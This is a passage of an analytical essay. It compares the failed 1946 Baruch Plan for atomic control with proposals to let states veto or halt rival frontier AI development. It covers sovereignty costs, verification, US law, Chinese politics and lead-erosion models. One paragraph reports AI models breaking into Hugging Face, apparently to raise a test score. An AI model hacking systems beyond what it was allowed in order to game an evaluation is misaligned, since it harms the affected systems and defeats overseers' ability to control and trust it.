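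The report did not cover punishment for violations. James Conant, a chemist on Acheson's committee, had told the consultants that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. The consultants expected a violation to lead to war in any case. One of them imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to seize a plant from the Authority's staff. In Wu's retelling, the ruler would need about a year to make a bomb, and in the meantime the other members would attack with conventional weapons, starting by bombing the plant. Lilienthal accepted that the plan could only provide warning. He and Acheson thought absolute security was unattainable.

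### No veto to protect violators

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservative opinion trusted, to present the American position at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. He kept much of its structure but wanted to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he added a demand for penalties.

Baruch thought the warning period might be as short as three months and technical progress could shorten it further. He therefore wanted penalties as well as a warning, and he knew that penalties would raise the problem of the veto, because the ultimate penalty was war. According to Wu, the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable in the political conditions of the time. Two of the three military chiefs Baruch consulted, Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, also had doubts, but Truman approved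 the idea.

Baruch presented the plan on June 14, 1946, in a speech reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He proposed lifting the veto only for atomic energy. The offences included possessing a bomb, separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work and running a dangerous project without a licence. He argued that punishment had to be swift because he estimated that a state that seized a plant could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

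A later American memorandum argued that the proposal preserved the principle of great-power unanimity, because each state would give up its veto voluntarily by signing. It also suggested widening the definition of "armed attack" in Article 51, the Charter's self-defence clause, to cover some preparations for an atomic attack. States could then have used force against a violator without a Council decision.

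The United States had insisted on the veto only a year before it tried to lift it for atomic energy. Wu attributes the change partly to awe at the bomb and partly to the Soviet Union's frequent vetoes in the Council's first months. Washington had not turned against the veto in general. A 1947 New Zealand paper in the country's National Library records that the United States opposed any hasty attempt to amend the Charter.

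The United States would also have given up little by accepting the exception. The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes to act, so blocking a decision without a veto took five. The Soviet Union could usually count on two, its own and Poland's. The United States led the majority and could reasonably expect to win any vote that mattered. Although both powers would have given up the same legal right, only the Soviet Union was likely to be outvoted. An American government considering a similar bargain today would have to take into account the Gaza vote of 2025, in which the United States was alone against the other fourteen members.

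### American bombs last

Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile, but only after states had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into operation and set the punishments for violations. He gave no date. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had also left the date open, and Acheson's committee stressed that the American government would decide it under its own constitutional processes.

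Meanwhile the Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. This favoured the Americans, who knew little about Soviet deposits or how far Soviet scientists had got. Their ignorance was one of Moscow's few advantages. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards at once, after which the United States would decide whether to go on playing.

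Baruch's plan would have abolished the formal veto for everyone but left the United States, as the leading power, with an informal one, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would give up very little in the early stages, so it could abandon the process partway through and lose almost nothing. By then it would already have learned where the Soviet mines and laboratories were.

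The Americans wanted this order because they had sent most of their army home, while the Soviet Union still had large forces in Europe. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. According to a historian whom Wu cites, by January 1947 the United States had demobilised so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left it dangerously exposed. The United States also tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll less than a month after Baruch's speech, which probably weakened its case.

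### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days after Baruch that put disarmament before control. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, then negotiate controls. Two committees under the Security Council would handle compliance and the exchange of information, and the veto would remain. Each state would punish violations under its own laws.

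Gromyko later softened the last point. The New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he told a committee on July 31 that the Security Council could also impose international sanctions. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries of greatest concern, could each have vetoed sanctions against themselves.

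The Soviet government charged that the American plan would preserve an American monopoly. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the transition. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that the controlling organisation would in reality be American. Soviet officials also feared that inspectors would find targets for a preventive attack, and that foreigners with free access to the country would weaken the regime.

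Much of this criticism was fair. A state without the bomb would have opened its territory and given up its own project, while its rival kept a growing arsenal until a friendly majority declared the system safe. But Gromyko's plan was just as lopsided in the Soviet Union's favor. It would have eliminated American bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building, and Soviet negotiators admitted that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control.

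At the end of December 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the total of twelve countries matches the Commission, which consisted of the Council's eleven members and Canada. According to UN Security Council records, the Commission sent the Council its first report on December 31. No country had needed to cast a veto to block the plan, because an international authority could not control atomic energy in a country that refused to join.

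The Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission talked for another year, reported a deadlock in May 1948 and suspended discussions in November 1949, two months after it became public that the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Whether the veto clause sank the plan

Some accounts attribute much of the plan's failure to the dispute over the veto. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, writes that the Soviet Union abstained in December because it was unwilling to give up its veto, although the Soviet Union's stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. In July, Gromyko had said that his government could not accept any proposal that weakened the unanimity of the permanent members on any question of peace and security. The scholar Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history Wu draws on heavily, thought Baruch's demand looked to Moscow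 like an attack on the whole postwar settlement. The demand also let the Soviet Union oppose the plan on political grounds without having to argue about the technical controls.

The Soviet position was somewhat flexible. In 1947 Moscow proposed that the control agency make inspection decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer believed that if the Americans had asked which cases those were, the argument would have moved from the veto to the less sensitive question of what the agency could do. The Americans held to their original demand. Baruch had told the public so often that abolishing the veto was essential that they could not easily back down.

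Still, the plan would very probably have failed even without the veto clause. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that its failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each strong enough to produce it. Stalin had fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, watched the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

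Many Americans were also unenthusiastic. By the middle of 1946 the administration had largely given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Conant and the science adviser Vannevar Bush had estimated in 1944 that another country could catch up in about four, which proved almost exactly right. But Groves controlled the secret information and Truman listened to him, so the government saw less reason to bargain than it should have.

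This judgment rests on a single case, and, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, the evidence about Washington is better than the evidence about Moscow. Even if it is right, removing the clause would have been useful. It would have tested whether the Soviet Union had any interest in a deal, and denied both governments an easy public excuse for the deadlock.

### How far the veto mattered at all

Several of Baruch's critics thought the dispute over the veto was pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation in the UN would collapse and a veto would hardly matter. Wallace argued that the other parties to a treaty are free to respond to a violation however they choose, including by going to war, whatever happens in the Council. Zaidi and Dafoe agree and call the veto strategically irrelevant.

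They are mostly right about punishing a clear violation. A Council decision would have added legal authority and obliged reluctant states to join in sanctions, but no vote would have made attacking the Soviet Union safe. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues follows much the same logic by letting a party act against a violator without a prior vote.

Wallace's argument is weaker when someone has to order the halt. If a state builds a bomb after promising not to, or exceeds a fixed limit on training compute, the other parties can recognize the violation without a vote. But if an AI treaty allows training to continue until a council judges a particular program too dangerous, the developer has violated nothing until the council decides. A state that can veto that decision can lawfully keep training. Baruch probably overvalued the no-veto rule in 1946, but it would matter a great deal in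 an agreement that relied on discretionary halts.

### Lessons for AI, and their limits

Zaidi and Dafoe find it somewhat encouraging that the United States made such an offer at all. Frightening technology and a recent catastrophe made radical proposals respectable for a time, even among officials who thought mainly in terms of national power. But these officials backed international control while it seemed popular or favourable to the United States and dropped it when the Soviet Union refused their terms. Some people then advocated force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic facilities.

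They also identify two obstacles that better diplomacy would not have removed. Any transition to international control happens in stages, and each stage helps one side more than the other. Inspection intrusive enough to reassure the United States would also have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Both problems would arise in an AI agreement. Inspectors checking a data centre, for example, might learn how to sabotage it or copy what is inside.

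*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, treats the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. That seems right, but the group also describes the power that states give up in arms control as largely symbolic, which was not true in 1946. The Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and laboratories to a hostile power, and the United States would eventually have lost the weapon it relied on to defend Europe. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The weaker atomic agency that states created in 1957 somewhat supports this, although it did not stop the arms race between the great powers.

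AI differs from atomic energy in several ways that weaken the comparison. The strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, so a state may always have something to gain from going further. AI is also already used throughout the world economy, and monitoring it would disrupt far more industry than monitoring uranium did. Finally, the public had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. No AI system has yet done anything close to that, so a government asked to accept a halt might doubt that the danger exists.

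Other differences make an AI agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe think the powers might have found a symmetrical bargain more easily in 1946 if they had been roughly equal. The Soviet Union had no bomb, and the United States did not intend to give up its own soon. The American lead in AI is much smaller, so a universal halt would require both the United States and China to stop something they are already doing. Zaidi and Dafoe also judged great-power relations to be much less zero-sum than in the early Cold War, but they wrote that in 2021, before the United States tightened its controls on AI chips.

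## What a state gives up when others can halt its AI development

The Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan combined several complaints that are easier to judge separately. Losing a vote in the Security Council, for example, is a different kind of loss from letting inspectors learn where one's laboratories are. Scholars of international relations call such losses sovereignty costs. A foreign veto over AI would impose four: the state would lose control over whether development continues, expose secrets to inspectors, lose income and growth during a halt, and probably come into conflict with its own law and politics.

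### What counts as a sovereignty cost

In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal defined sovereignty costs broadly, to include anything from a different outcome on one issue to the loss of authority over a whole policy area and deeper encroachments on the state. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, objects that this definition covers any agreement that changes what a state does. The term more usually means a loss of autonomy. In that narrower sense, a treaty that only sets rules takes little or no sovereignty from a state, however much it burdens the state in other ways. A fixed cap on training compute only sets a rule, whereas a foreign veto lets others decide whether to halt a state's AI development.

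Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, similarly distinguish a commitment, in which a state promises to behave in a certain way, from a delegation, in which two or more states authorise an international body to make decisions or take actions. They expect states to give up more by delegating when the body is independent, when its decisions are legally binding and when the states involved want different things. They consider delegation on security, such as letting foreign officials command national troops, a particularly large sacrifice because it concerns the state's survival.

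A state that accepted a foreign veto over its AI development would lose a lot in nearly all these ways. If a single rival held the veto, the arrangement would hardly fit Bradley and Kelley's definition, because there would be no international body. The state also couldn't hope for the neutrality that a council or court might offer.

The same clause can also restrict one country far more than another. Bradley and Kelley point out that the Dominican Republic and Iran may accept identical nuclear restrictions, but only Iran gives up something it could plausibly have done. Most countries would give up nothing by promising to halt frontier training on demand. The promise would restrict almost only the United States and China, so wide support for such a treaty elsewhere would be weak evidence that these two would sign it.

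### Losing the decision

A government that delegates a decision does not know how others will later use that power. In the late 1960s, the United States let the International Court of Justice (ICJ) settle disputes under a convention on consular relations. The convention mostly dealt with matters such as the immunity of consuls, but it also gave arrested foreigners a right to certain notices. From the late 1990s, the ICJ used that provision to rule on American criminal procedure in death-penalty cases. Bradley and Kelley write that this made the arrangement much more burdensome for the United States, which eventually withdrew from it.

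An AI council could expand its role in much the same way. Suppose states authorised it to halt training runs that risked a loss of human control. A few years later, it might decide that a model's hacking ability, or its effect on employment, also counted as a danger. Finke expects governments and experts to disagree about how to weigh these risks. He also thinks a state's view of AI's risks and benefits will probably change faster than its views in other policy areas. A government would therefore hand over a decision before it could estimate how important that decision was.

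### Showing a rival too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring a state closely enough to reassure its rival may also show the rival how to beat it in a war or an arms race.

Their model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not succeeded. Let G be what the arming state gains from success compared with being punished, k the cost of trying, and S the value that an agreement creates by sparing both sides a costly conflict. If future payoffs count at full value, an agreement can deter secret cheating only if

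[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the monitoring state could offer, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. For illustration, let G be 10, S be 3 and k be 0.5. If secret arming has a 20% chance of success in each period, monitors must catch at least 38% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30%, they must catch 76%. Faster AI research would raise the required detection rate in the same way, because a cheater would need less time to gain an advantage.

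Coe and Vaynman then add an upper limit on openness. If inspections reveal too much, the monitoring state does better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. The other state foresees this and refuses to open up that far. An agreement is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. They find that without the upper limit, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could make monitoring as thorough as necessary.

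Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced outsiders that the programs were over, which contributed to the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between inspection and security in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. They chose cases that differed widely in period, weapons and the states involved to see how broadly the theory applied. The conflict was severe at times in all three cases, which together cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and they infer that it explains a substantial share of failures to control arms. But the 40% figure measures the size of these arms races, not how often the conflict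 was decisive.

The conflict between monitoring and secrecy is worse when the restricted activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, and when other secrets lie close to it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which takes a few large plants and a lot of time, with a ban on turning the material into weapons, which many military bases could do quickly and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Large training runs are more like producing the material and research on better algorithms is more like turning it into weapons, so a halt that covered research would need much more intrusive monitoring than one that covered only large training runs.

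The most valuable secrets in AI are often inside the buildings that inspectors would visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists model weights, algorithms, and training and user data among these secrets. Someone who copied the weights of a leading American model would have the model itself, so an inspection meant to slow the race could erase the American lead. China has weaker models and so less to lose from such theft. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and conceals much of its affairs, because inspectors may learn about corruption, economic weakness or divisions within the government.

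Better engineering could reduce how much a state must reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would see less unrelated activity. Aarne and Petrie hope that their proposed security processors could prove that a chip had followed the rules without revealing the data it handled. Each side would have to trust the processor, however, and Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One of their solutions is to put two processors in every device, one made by each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is fairly optimistic that large-scale AI suits such methods. But nobody has yet built a system that both governments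 trust, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects low-tech methods to be critical if states need verification soon. Those methods would probably require more inspectors and reveal more to them.

### The cost of standing still

The 50,000-chip data centre described earlier would contain about $1.6 billion of H100s at 2025 prices. If the chips lose their value evenly over four years, a six-month halt that left them idle would waste around $200 million. A halt that covered only training would waste much less, because the owner could still run existing models on the chips.

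Delay would probably cost a state far more than idle hardware would. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI development to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth and a halt delayed that gain by a year, the American economy would afterwards be about 1% smaller than without the halt, a loss of roughly $300 billion a year at its present size. This estimate is high for that growth rate, because companies would keep finding new uses for existing models during the halt.

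A foreign veto could also do economic damage even if no one used it. Investors in a new data centre would want a higher return to cover the risk that another government would close it. A fixed limit would restrict them too, but they could plan for it.

### The Senate and the courts

A US president who signed a treaty containing a foreign veto would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, so 34 of the 100 senators could defeat it. The House of Representatives has no vote on treaties, which Hathaway describes as unusual among the world's constitutions. A president could instead seek a congressional–executive agreement, which needs a simple majority in both houses. Hathaway favours using these agreements more often, though some scholars doubt that they can constitutionally replace treaties. A president who used one to get around a hostile Senate minority would probably face that objection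 at once.

Many American lawyers and politicians also object in principle to giving foreign bodies authority over Americans. Hathaway discusses the New Sovereigntists, a group of scholars who think that modern international law moves power from elected lawmakers to distant and unaccountable organisations. One of them, John Yoo, warned against giving rulemaking authority to organisations that lack American openness and accountability. A Chinese official with power over an American data centre would be much easier to criticise on these grounds than most of the institutions the group had in mind.

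Even a treaty that passed the Senate might not make a later halt order binding on an American company. The main precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. The protocol banned the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved at their meetings. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for such uses, including up to 7,659 tons of new production. They also said each country should take its existing stocks into account.

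The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted the full 7,659 tons, although the national stockpile appeared to be at least that large. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore American law. The court ruled that the decisions were not law. If they were, Congress would either have given lawmaking power to an international body or have allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges gave the hypothetical example of a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They wrote that nobody would think this agreement had changed American law. Other countries could enforce such decisions only through negotiation.

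If an AI council ordered a halt to a particular program, it would do so after ratification, so the Senate would not have approved the order itself. Unless Congress had passed a law to enforce such orders, an American company might be free to go on training while the United States was in breach of the treaty. A limit of 10^24 FLOP written into the treaty would largely avoid this problem, because the Senate would have approved the number.

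The ruling is limited to what happens "without congressional action", and Congress had already written into the Clean Air Act that the Protocol included later "adjustments", formal changes that need no new ratification. Congress can apparently accept some future decisions in advance. For methyl bromide, however, it tied the EPA to the phaseout schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998. Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the court had not decided whether American judges must obey an international tribunal whose authority the United States has accepted. The Supreme Court dealt with part of that question in 2008, when it held in *Medellín v. Texas* that a judgment of the ICJ was not automatically enforceable in American courts.

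Congress could let the president enforce an AI council's orders. The executive already has some power of this kind, which it used in 2026 when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But an American official would decide whether to carry out each order, and a later Congress could repeal the law. China would probably regard this as a hidden American right to refuse. If the law instead removed the official's discretion, it would raise the constitutional doubts that the D.C. Circuit avoided.

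### Non-interference and the Party

China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties and in practice does not defy the Communist Party leadership. Chinese courts are unlikely to let a company ignore a halt that the leadership has accepted.

The political obstacles in China are at least as large as in the United States. Chinese diplomats have defended non-interference in other states' internal affairs since the 1950s, and the principle appears in the preamble to the country's constitution. It allows some inspections, because a state can invite inspectors without regarding them as interference. An American order to shut down a Chinese data centre would be much harder to reconcile with the principle, even if China had agreed to such orders in a treaty.

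A foreign veto would also conflict with the Chinese Communist Party's authority. Since 2018, China's constitution has described Party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, and in 2023 the Party created a central commission to direct science and technology. Its leaders treat technological self-reliance as a matter of national security, and American chip controls have given them good reason to. An outside body that could halt China's frontier AI program would have power in an area where the Party does not accept rival authorities even within China.

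The Party's control could make a Chinese halt quick to carry out but hard for others to rely on, because the leaders who ordered companies to stop could order them to start again. Bradley and Kelley suggest that breaking an international obligation has greater consequences for states with strong internal mechanisms for carrying it out. An American government that accepted a veto and passed a law to enforce it might therefore bind itself more tightly than a Chinese government that signed the same text, and American negotiators would probably notice this.

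Neither the United States nor China has a single agency that could manage a halt. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides, in which the officials who know how to test frontier models have no authority over them, and those with authority often cannot judge the models. In the United States, CAISI has the most testing experience but no power over releases. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In China the internet regulator, the industry and foreign ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake, and no body is clearly in charge of assessing frontier risks. Either government would therefore find it hard to dispute a rival's claim that one of its own models was dangerous, which makes a foreign veto riskier to accept.

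Domestic politics can also make agreement easier. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of Jane Vaynman's new book, uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can enable rivals to reach arms control agreements. The present obstacles in Washington and Beijing are therefore not permanent, though negotiators cannot plan a treaty around a change of leader.

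### Would any major power agree?

Many people conclude that no major power will ever give a rival a binding say over a core security technology. The argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI is a core security technology.
2. A foreign veto takes more from a state than a limit fixed in advance.
3. A state that accepts a foreign veto loses sovereignty, even if it consents.
4. No major power will accept such a loss while it is free to refuse.

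Frontier AI training is a core security technology, but most everyday uses of AI are not. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states do not want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses. A hospital's use of a model to summarise patient records, for example, has little to do with national security. Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate in frontier training, because one training run can produce a model that both writes good business software and finds flaws in a rival's networks. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified, voluntary process for assessing the hacking abilities of new models before release, so Washington already treats some commercial models as matters of national security. A veto that covered only training would do less economic damage than one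 that covered all AI, but it would still apply to the part of AI that governments most want to control.

A foreign veto takes more from a state than a fixed limit in most respects. It lets others make a decision that, under a fixed limit, the state would have made itself when it signed. The state probably also has to reveal more, because inspectors can check a compute limit by monitoring chips, while a council judging whether a model is dangerous needs to know what the model can do. In American law, a later order to halt is harder to enforce than a limit written into the treaty. It is less clear which does more economic harm, because a strict limit slows a program every day and a veto may never be used. If a fixed limit would delay a program by one year, and a veto carried a 20% chance of a two-year halt, the veto's expected delay would be less than half as long. A government might still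 prefer the limit, because it cannot reliably estimate the chance of a halt, and a rival could order one at the most damaging moment.

Consent weakens the third premise. Hathaway argues that a state uses its sovereignty when it delegates authority, because it chooses to delegate and can usually take the authority back. For example, she rejects the claim that members of the World Trade Organization have lost sovereignty in a meaningful way, because they can leave. Delegation can also bring a state something it could not get alone, and a fair account of sovereignty would include this gain along with the loss. The United States has no lawful way to stop a dangerous training run in China today, and a mutual veto would give it one.

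Hathaway recognises limits to her argument that matter a great deal for AI. The government that consents may bind successors who disagree with it, the state's preferences may change, the body may exceed its original powers, and a stronger state may have pressed a weaker one into signing. Most importantly, her argument depends on the state being free to take authority back. A foreign veto over AI would do little good if a state could cancel it on the day it received an order to halt, so designers try to make leaving slow or physically difficult. The better they succeed, the less reason a government has to believe it remains in control. For a veto built into the chips, I think the premise that the state gives up control is largely right.

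The premise that states never delegate authority is too strong. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) found that almost half of international agreements delegate some authority, and that states delegate to outside bodies more often when they face uncertainty or enforcement problems, both of which are severe in AI. But states most often delegate dispute settlement, which is very different from letting a rival shut down a strategic program, so the finding doesn't show that they would delegate here.

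How much a government fears AI probably matters more than how much sovereignty it would give up. Finke expects sovereignty to count for less when states believe strongly in the danger. He points to the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke thinks such fear helps explain why states accepted International Atomic Energy Agency inspections that they might otherwise have rejected as too expensive or intrusive. But inspections are easier to accept than orders to stop, so the example is only partial evidence that states would accept a foreign veto.

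A leading state that did share the fear might still offer less than a veto. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto as a way to preserve the balance of power, but they expect a leader to prefer a narrower promise that would let it keep most of the benefits of its lead, such as not developing technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. They consider that promise extremely hard to verify. A lagging state would also have reason to reject it, because by the time an unforeseen threat appeared, that state might be too far behind to bargain.

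Even if both states signed, either could later cheat. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and that a small loss of sovereignty would be enough if the other signatories had no physical means of halting its program. This is a judgment he does not test against past treaties, but it fits the incentives. A government that thought a halt order unjustified, and risked mainly its reputation by ignoring it, would be strongly tempted to continue in secret. Hardware that enforced the order would make cheating harder, but it would also give a reluctant government a stronger reason not to sign.

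## The fear that a rival would use a halt to erase a lead

A government might accept these losses of sovereignty if it trusted the state that could order the halt. The United States and China do not trust each other that much. A common American objection to AI treaties is that China would exploit any limit to catch up. Applied to a foreign veto, the objection is that China would call an American program dangerous, have it stopped and use the time to close the gap. The reasoning is roughly this:

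1. A lead in frontier AI is valuable.
2. A laggard gains when the leader has to stop.
3. Evidence of danger is ambiguous enough to serve as a pretext.
4. So a laggard with a right to stop the leader will misuse it.

In their 2025 Lawfare article *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer call technological dominance a key component of American national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions whether sacrificing regulation to win an AI race would bring large security gains. But a government that expects large gains from a lead will fear losing them, even if that expectation is wrong.

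At least for now, evidence of danger is ambiguous enough that a government could use it as a pretext to halt a rival's program. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government could have sincerely concluded that OpenAI had lost control of them and needed to stop. A government that only wanted to delay OpenAI could have cited the same facts. A third government could reasonably have thought a halt excessive, because the models seem to have been trying to get a better test score.

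Prolonging a halt would be even easier than starting one. OpenAI and Anthropic largely resumed training once they had strengthened their safeguards. If China had held a veto over the restart, it could have kept asking for more tests without inventing a danger, because no developer can yet prove that a frontier model is safe.

Still, a laggard with the power to call a halt might not misuse it. It would have a motive and an opportunity, but it would also weigh the harm a false alarm would do to its own interests. That harm depends largely on whether the halt binds the state that calls it.

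### Relative gains

The worry about who gains more is much older than AI. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states have no authority above them to protect them from one another, so they watch their relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with others. A state may therefore reject an agreement that would benefit it if a partner would benefit more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula Grieco proposed for this. If V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the difference, the state values the agreement at

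V − k(W − V).

In Lieshout's example, a state would gain 25 from an agreement and its partner would gain 60. The state subtracts the gap of 35, multiplied by a factor k, from its own gain. If k is 0.7, the agreement is worth 0.5 to the state, which would barely accept it. If k is 0.8, the agreement is worth −3 and the state would refuse.

The same formula shows why a laggard might order a halt that hurt it. Suppose a halt reduced the laggard's payoff by 5 and the leader's by 20. The laggard would value the halt at −5 + 15k, which is positive whenever k is greater than one-third.

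Lieshout objects that Grieco neglects what happens to a state that refuses to cooperate. A state may resent an ally's larger gains, but it will join the alliance if the alternative is destruction. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter less as the number of competitors grows. Grieco attacked the assumptions behind this result in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), and Snidal answered with a further proof. Their disagreement matters little here because frontier AI is close to a two-state contest, and Snidal also expects relative gains to impede cooperation in that case.

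Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, links states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas earlier work had mostly explained it by assuming different preferences. On this view, Washington and Beijing would probably worry less about a few months' lead if neither could turn it into a military threat.

### A seven-month lead under different halts

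The following numbers are only an illustration. The American lead is seven months, the average that Epoch AI reports since 2023, and a halt lasts six months. A program has a speed of 1 when it works normally and 0 when it stops. Then

lead afterwards = 7 − 6 × (laggard's speed − leader's speed).

| Six-month halt | Leader's speed | Laggard's speed | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted halt of the leader | 0 | 1 | 1 month |
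| Universal halt that everyone obeys | 0 | 0 | 7 months |
| Universal halt, laggard secretly works at half speed | 0 | 0.5 | 4 months |
| Universal halt, leader secretly works at half speed | 0.5 | 0 | 10 months |
| Targeted halt of the laggard | 1 | 0 | 13 months |

A targeted halt shortens the leader's advantage by a month for every month it lasts, so a rival that is behind has a strong motive to order one on weak evidence. If the lead were four months, the shortest that Epoch AI has measured, a six-month targeted halt would put China two months ahead.

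A universal halt doesn't help an honest laggard catch up, because the laggard has to stop too. A leader that fears false alarms therefore has good reason to insist that every halt bind the state that calls it. Its main worry then becomes cheating, which would close the gap more slowly than a one-sided halt. A laggard working secretly at half speed would need 14 months to erase a seven-month lead.

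The leader could misuse a targeted halt as well. The United States could nearly double its lead by stopping Chinese programs for six months, and it might find a pretext just as easily. American critics rarely discuss this, but a Chinese government considering a mutual veto would.

### What the example leaves out

Theft could erase the whole lead at once. If Chinese agents copied the weights of the best American model during a halt, the United States would have no newer model in training to restore its lead.

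Legitimate and illegitimate copying also affect how quickly a laggard catches up with a leader that has stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. The second source dries up as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader halts, a the progress that the follower's own research adds each month, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. In the simplest version, where a stays constant, the follower catches up after

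(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

For a follower six months behind, Gan assumes a catch-up time of 12 months, a figure from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. By the formula, that follower would still have about 31% of the gap to close after a six-month halt, whereas the subtraction in the table would have it fully caught up. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of learning from the leader would lengthen the catch-up time to 14.9 months, so the current crackdown on distillation may reduce how much of their lead American companies would lose in a halt. But a follower that had as much computing power as the leader, and didn't need to copy the leader, would have a catch-up time of only 4.4 months.

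Even if every state initially obeys a halt on AI development, a laggard that later breaks the agreement can catch up faster if states have kept installing chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that cheats at the start of a universal halt would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader. That time falls to about ten months if it cheats after six months, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the halt, but the leader would have less time to respond to a breach. American chip controls might slow this decline in catch-up time for China, while a secret stockpile of chips would speed it up.

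If a halt covered only large training runs, the lead could also shrink or grow depending on whose researchers made more progress on algorithms.

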